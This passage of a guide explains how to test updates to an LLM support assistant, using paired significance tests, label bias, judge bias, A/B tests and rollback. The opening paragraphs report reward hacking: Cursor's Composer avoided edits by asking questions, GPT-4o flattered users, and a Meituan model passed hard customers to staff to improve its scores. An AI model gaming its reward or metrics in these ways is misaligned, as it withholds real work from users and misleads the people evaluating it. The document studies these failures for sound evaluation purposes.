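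Questions are sometimes the right response, so Cursor could not treat them all as failures. But the reward never penalized them, however many Composer asked. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward. Cursor does not describe the change in its post.

This failure can also inflate the first measure in the A/B table, the share of edits that users keep, because users keep more of an agent's edits when it makes only safe ones. A higher share is therefore an improvement only if the agent still edits about as often as it should, and the A/B results don't include how often it edits.

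Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is harder to hide from real users than in a simulation, because people trying to get work done will react when the model fails. That is plausible for broken tool calls, which leave a task undone, but much less plausible for flattery. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* also calls the GPT-4o episode reward hacking, but the A/B test suggested that users liked the new version. As Jackson and colleagues say, the argument holds if the reward captures what users want. Composer's users typically react within an hour of an edit, which is long enough to notice that the code doesn't run, but a security hole may go unnoticed for months.

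## Testing whether an update helped

Suppose the shop trains a candidate on three months of corrections and tests both versions on the same 1,000 held-out cases. The old version gets 800 right and the candidate gets 820. The strength of the evidence from this 2-point gain depends on how many individual cases changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong.

### The same gain from different changes

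The candidate might have fixed 60 cases that the old version got wrong and broken 40 that it got right. Or it might have fixed 120 and broken 100. The other cases, which both versions got right or both got wrong, don't help to show which version is better. If the two were equally good, each changed case would be as likely to be a fix as a break, like the toss of a coin. The number of fixes $f$ minus the number of breaks $b$ would then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{f+b}$, which gives the test statistic

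$$z = \frac{f-b}{\sqrt{f+b}}$$

| Fixed | Broken | Gain | $z$ | 95% interval for the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 2 points | 2.0 | 0.04 to 3.96 points |
| 120 | 100 | 2 points | 1.35 | −0.9 to 4.9 points |

The usual threshold is 1.96, so the first result just passes and the second doesn't. McNemar published this test in 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) adapt it to language models in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, and they prefer exact coin-toss probabilities to the approximation above. For 60 fixes in 100 changes, the exact two-sided p-value is 0.057, so the first result is borderline too.

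If the shop compared only the two totals, treating 800 and 820 as results from separate sets of cases, the margin of error would be 3.4 points, compared with about 2 points for the paired comparison with 100 changes. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calls pairing a "free" gain in precision, which arises because two models usually get many of the same questions right or wrong.

### How many cases the shop needs

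The shop can work out the size of the test before it runs it. Let $p$ be the share of cases that change, $\delta$ the true gain and $N$ the number of cases. The standard error of the measured gain is about $\sqrt{p/N}$. To pass the 5% threshold, the measured gain has to be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. For that to happen 80% of the time, the true gain must lie another 0.84 standard errors higher, so $\delta = 2.8\sqrt{p/N}$ and

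$$N = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,p}{\delta^2}$$

If 10% of cases change and the gain is 2 points, the shop needs $7.85 \times 0.10 / 0.02^2$, or about 2,000 cases. With only 1,000, it would miss a real 2-point gain about half the time. If 22% of cases change, it needs about 4,300 to detect the same gain.

The formula assumes that cases are independent. The shop needs more cases if they come in groups that tend to change together, such as several messages from one customer or many cases under one policy. With $m$ cases per group and a correlation of $\rho$ between their changes, the number needed grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Five messages per customer and a correlation of 0.2 would raise 2,000 cases to about 3,600. Miller gives examples from the scores of single models. Accounting for the grouping tripled the standard error on a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, but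 raised it by only 10% on another reading test. When the standard error triples, the same precision requires nine times as many cases, and the extra cases have to come from new groups.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving money by dropping test cases whose results are unlikely to change. They ran one model ten times with some randomness on a test of 12,032 questions and removed those it always got right or always got wrong. This nearly halved the test, and the remaining questions included 86% to 89% of the changes that appeared when they compressed the model. Compression disturbs a model only slightly, but fine-tuning can break cases that the old version never got wrong, which this method would have removed.

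### Changes that come from chance

A model's score on a test case can change even if the model hasn't been updated. When Kübler and colleagues ran the same model twice with the same settings, including a temperature of zero, 1.3% of its 25,282 scores changed. Using different hardware or software changed up to 2.8%. These changes come from rounding errors, which can lead the model to choose a different word. In these reruns, the improvements and declines in scores nearly cancelled out.

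A model's replies vary more from run to run when it samples them. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, had Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 answer 2,000 questions ten times each. The average score rose by 1.6 points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1. Among questions that weren't too easy or too hard to show a change, Llama 3.1 did reliably better on 34% and reliably worse on 28%. A single run at temperature zero missed 42% of the questions that had reliably changed and wrongly flagged 25% of those that hadn't.

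So the shop shouldn't assume that all 40 broken cases are real losses. It can have both versions answer each case several times and average the results. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from very easy to very hard, four answers per question halve the variance of a model's score. Lowering the temperature for the test is a worse solution, because it tests the model at a setting customers won't use. In another of Miller's examples, a lower temperature raises the average score from 67% to 75%.

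### Who labels the test cases

The labels have to come from people who haven't seen either version's output, so that anchoring doesn't inflate the scores. For refunds, a reviewer could read the message, the order and the policy, and write down the correct decision and any facts the reply must contain. The shop can then score both replies against that record.

Several people should label each case. If each person makes a random mistake in 10% of cases, a majority of three is wrong in 2.8% and a majority of five in 0.9%. With a single reviewer, a true gain of 2 points would shrink to 1.6 on average, because a wrong label makes a fix look like a break, or the reverse. Detecting the gain would then take 56% more cases than with error-free labels.

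The test cases should also be more recent than the training data. If the shop split its log at random, two complaints about the same damaged delivery could be divided between the training and test sets, and the candidate would be tested on an incident it had already seen. Later cases are also more similar to those the new version will face.

None of this removes a bias that all the reviewers share. Suppose the shop's staff wrongly demand returns from customers who write in poor English, and the same staff label the test. Of the 60 cases that the test counts as fixed by the candidate, 30 could be cases where the old version correctly let the customer keep the item and the candidate has learned to demand it back.

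| Standard | Fixed | Broken | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The staff's labels | 60 | 40 | +2 points |
| The written policy | 30 | 70 | −4 points |

Every such case is a break that gets counted as a fix, so 30 wrong labels in 1,000 are enough to turn a 4-point loss into an apparent 2-point gain. A larger test labelled by the same people would only make the shop more confident in the wrong answer.

People outside the team therefore need to label part of the test, but only a small part. If both versions make the same decision on a case, its label can't affect which version scores higher. The outsiders can settle the comparison by judging the 100 cases where the versions differ, mixed with some others so that they can't guess why they got these cases. They should be people with a different source of knowledge, such as those who wrote the refund policy, because colleagues who learned the job from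 the same staff might repeat the mistake.

### Reading the broken cases

An update can break many cases without lowering average accuracy. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 1 and Llama 2 on the same data to pick the most sensible ending for a short text. Accuracy rose only from 72.74% with Llama 1 to 72.91% with Llama 2, but 10.27% of all cases went from right to wrong. This update replaced the underlying model, so fine-tuning an existing model on corrections might break fewer cases.

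Researchers call this share the negative flip rate, but they calculate it in two ways. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which defined the rate for image recognition, divides the broken cases by all cases, so the shop's 40 broken cases give a rate of 4%. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides them by the cases the old version got right, which gives 5%.

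Echterhoff and colleagues also tried to prevent breaks. They trained the new model further, towards the old model's predictions where the new model would have chosen a wrong word, and towards its own earlier predictions elsewhere. The share of broken cases fell from 10.27% to 6.10%. Accuracy also rose to 79.53%, so some of the reduction may reflect a better model. They warn that the method could carry over the old model's biases, which would be a serious drawback if the update was meant to remove one.

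Another option is to send risky requests to the old model. Sheng and Lu looked for signs that the new model would fail on a request the old one handled correctly, such as the new model having low confidence in its answer. No sign worked for every task and update. In three examples, they sent the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one showed a clear net gain, of 1.8 points on a 164-problem coding test, or about three problems. They had also chosen the sign after seeing the results.

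Since the shop can't reliably predict what an update will break, it should read all 40. A clumsy greeting matters less than a promise to refund the wrong amount. The shop can add the most important cases to a permanent regression set, along with past errors that must not return.

The shop needs a realistic limit on new errors in this set. Suppose the set has 300 cases that the old version once got right, and that version gets each of them right 95% of the time. On a second run, it would fail about 15. With a limit of two new errors, like the one at Fastino Labs, the shop would reject even the version already in service. The shop could run the old version several times to see how many failures are normal, and reserve a limit of zero for errors it can't tolerate even occasionally.

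### Old abilities and refusals

A shop that trains on refund cases also needs a small test suite for everything else, such as delivery questions in Spanish, simple arithmetic and requests that the assistant should refuse. The refusal tests should include harmless requests too, because a model that refused everything would otherwise pass. They also need enough cases, since a candidate that refuses all 300 harmful requests in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as 1%.

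If nine abilities are tested separately at the 5% level, an unchanged model has a 37% chance of failing at least one test. Pooling all the cases avoids these false alarms but can hide a loss in one area. Kübler and colleagues propose a largest-drop test, which finds the ability with the most significant loss, then simulates coin tosses to see how often chance alone would produce a loss that large in any ability. For one lightly compressed model, the pooled test detected no significant loss (p = 0.21), but the largest-drop test did (p = 0.014). They tested many compressed models, so this result could be chance, but it would justify a closer look at the ability that dropped.

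The shop shouldn't use the same test suite to choose a candidate and to judge it. If it trains ten candidates that are only as good as the old version, the best could easily score a point higher on 1,000 cases by chance. Joshi and colleagues therefore chose their settings on one part of each test and reported results on another, except for tool use, which had too few questions to split.

### Results for each group of customers

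A gain of 2 points on 1,000 cases could combine a 3-point gain on 900 cases from customers who write fluent English (a net 27 fixes) with a 7-point loss on 100 cases from customers who don't (a net 7 breaks). Results can also differ by subject. In Cacioli's tests, updating made Llama worse at physics and Qwen worse at law, although both models improved on average.

One hundred cases are too few to establish such a loss. If the results change on 10% of them, the loss would have to be about 9 points for the shop to have an 80% chance of detecting it. To detect a loss of 5 points, the shop could add cases from the smaller group until it has about 300, then weight the groups by their real size when it calculates the overall score.

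Some biases are easier to test directly. For example, the shop can write each complaint in both fluent and poor English, keeping the facts the same. The decision should be the same for both messages, so the shop can check whether the candidate's decisions differ more often than the old version's did. This test needs no labels, so the reviewers' bias can't affect it.

### Checking the LLM judge

Scoring thousands of replies by hand is expensive, so many companies use an LLM judge. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several known problems with these judges, including preferences for replies in a certain position, longer replies and their own replies. The shop can reduce the effect of position by showing the judge each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same reply wins both times.

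A judge's preference for its own answers is harder to interpret. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than the rest of the panel did. But in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue that many such results reflect guesswork. A judge that got a question wrong may be unable to distinguish the better answer, and may pick its own by chance. To test this, they replaced the judge's inferior answer with an equally inferior one from another model. On reading questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 33.5% of the time, but for other models' wrong answers even more often. On general requests, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own by 22.9 points. Overall, about half of the earlier results remained statistically significant.

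A judge's guesswork mainly adds noise to the shop's comparison, but its favouritism can bias the result. That risk is probably small if the old version and the candidate are equally related to the judge. It is greater if the judge also wrote some of the training data, because the candidate may then have learned the judge's style. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them, so using a judge from another company is a sensible precaution.

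A capable model used as a judge may still be unable to do the work it is judging to the required standard. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the research group Epoch AI's standard for employees when given tasks from the group's own work, though two of them lead its capabilities index. A model that can't do a job to that standard may also struggle to recognise when another model has.

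The shop should check the judge separately on each version. Suppose both versions get 800 of 1,000 cases right, but the candidate writes more smoothly. The judge passes every correct reply, but it also passes 10% of the old version's bad replies and 25% of the candidate's. The old version scores 820 and the candidate 850, so the candidate appears to gain 3 points although it is no more accurate. Across both versions, the judge would still agree with people on more than 95% of replies. To find the problem, people would have to grade a sample of replies from both versions without knowing which version wrote each one, and the shop would have to compare the judge's error rates on the two versions.

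Upgrading the judge can also look like a change in the model being tested. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) compared models as judges of search results. Llama 3.1 misjudged 6.7% of the cases that Llama 3 had judged correctly with the same prompt. For Gemini 3.8 Flash and its predecessor, the figure was 2.3%. The shop should therefore score both versions with the same judge on the same day, rather than reuse last month's score for the old version.

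### What the review added

Even a real gain doesn't show that reviewing the outputs was worthwhile. The shop might have done as well with a better prompt, or by training on the drafts as the model wrote them. It can run these alternatives on the same 1,000 cases (the results are invented):

| Version | Cases right |
|---|---|
| Old version, no update | 800 |
| Old version with the £50 rule in its prompt | 815 |
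| Trained on the drafts before review | 806 |
| Trained on the drafts after review | 820 |

The two trained versions should use the same customer messages, the same number of examples and equally careful tuning, so that they differ only in what the reviewers did. Here, the reviewers' work accounts for 14 of the 20 extra correct answers, and further training on refund cases accounts for the other 6. A version trained only on the drafts that staff approved would show how much of the 14 came from discarding bad drafts and how much from correcting them.

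The new prompt produced three quarters of the gain with no training and almost no risk to old abilities. If results differ on 10% of cases, the shop would need about 31,000 cases to show that training beats the prompt by half a point. If it can't measure that difference, the prompt is the better choice for now, and the shop can test whether training adds anything to it.

Testing one candidate is enough to decide whether to release it, but to conclude that review helps, the shop should train each version several times, since the order of the examples and other random choices affect the result. Echterhoff and colleagues found that the standard deviation of accuracy across three training runs was only 0.12 points, but results could vary much more when training on a few hundred corrections.

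### Testing on live customers

Held-out cases can't show how customers react, so a candidate that passes should go into an A/B test. An A/B test needs far more cases because each customer gets only one version, so the shop can't pair the results. Suppose 10% of customers contact the shop again about the same problem. To detect a fall to 9% with 80% power, the shop needs about 13,500 customers in each group.

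The outcome used to judge an update shouldn't be one that training directly rewarded, as thumbs-up ratings were for GPT-4o. The test also has to allow time for the outcome to appear. A customer will prefer a draft that promises a refund in 3 days to one that promises it in 10, but will complain on the fourth day if the refund hasn't arrived. The shop could count repeat contacts and disputed refunds within 30 days, and include only customers whose 30 days have passed. It should include everyone it assigned to a version, even those whose cases went to support staff. Otherwise, a version could improve its results by passing every difficult customer to staff, as Meituan's DPO model did.

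Assigning each customer to one version keeps the two from mixing within a conversation. But if the same staff handle drafts from both versions, they may learn habits from one and apply them to the other. The shop could instead assign each team to one version, but it would then have only a few large groups to compare.

Before the test begins, the shop should write down the main outcome, the length of the test and the largest loss it would accept. If it checked the results five times and stopped at the first p-value below 0.05, an unchanged model would appear to differ about 14% of the time. A difference that isn't significant doesn't prove that two versions are equally good. To release a cheaper model as no worse than the current one, the shop should require the whole confidence interval for the difference to exclude any loss larger than the one it agreed to accept.

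### Gradual release and rollback

A gradual release protects customers from errors that the tests missed, but its early stages will probably reveal only common ones. If a serious error occurs once in 1,000 conversations, the first 500 conversations have a 39% chance of including it. The shop would need about 3,000 for a 95% chance. One afternoon without a serious error is therefore weak evidence that the update is safe to expand from 1% of customers to 10%, and the shop should wait for a set number of conversations at each stage.

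The shop should also decide in advance what will trigger a rollback. One refund to the wrong person might be enough, while a small rise in repeat contacts would need more data to justify one. To roll back quickly, the shop has to keep the old weights running with the prompt, search index and tools they were used with, because the old model with a new prompt is another untested version.

Restoring the old version doesn't undo the messages already sent to customers by the new one, so staff need a list of those conversations and any promises in them. The shop should also label every draft in the log with the version that produced it. Otherwise, drafts that staff approved during the bad release could be used in the next round of training and bring the same errors back.
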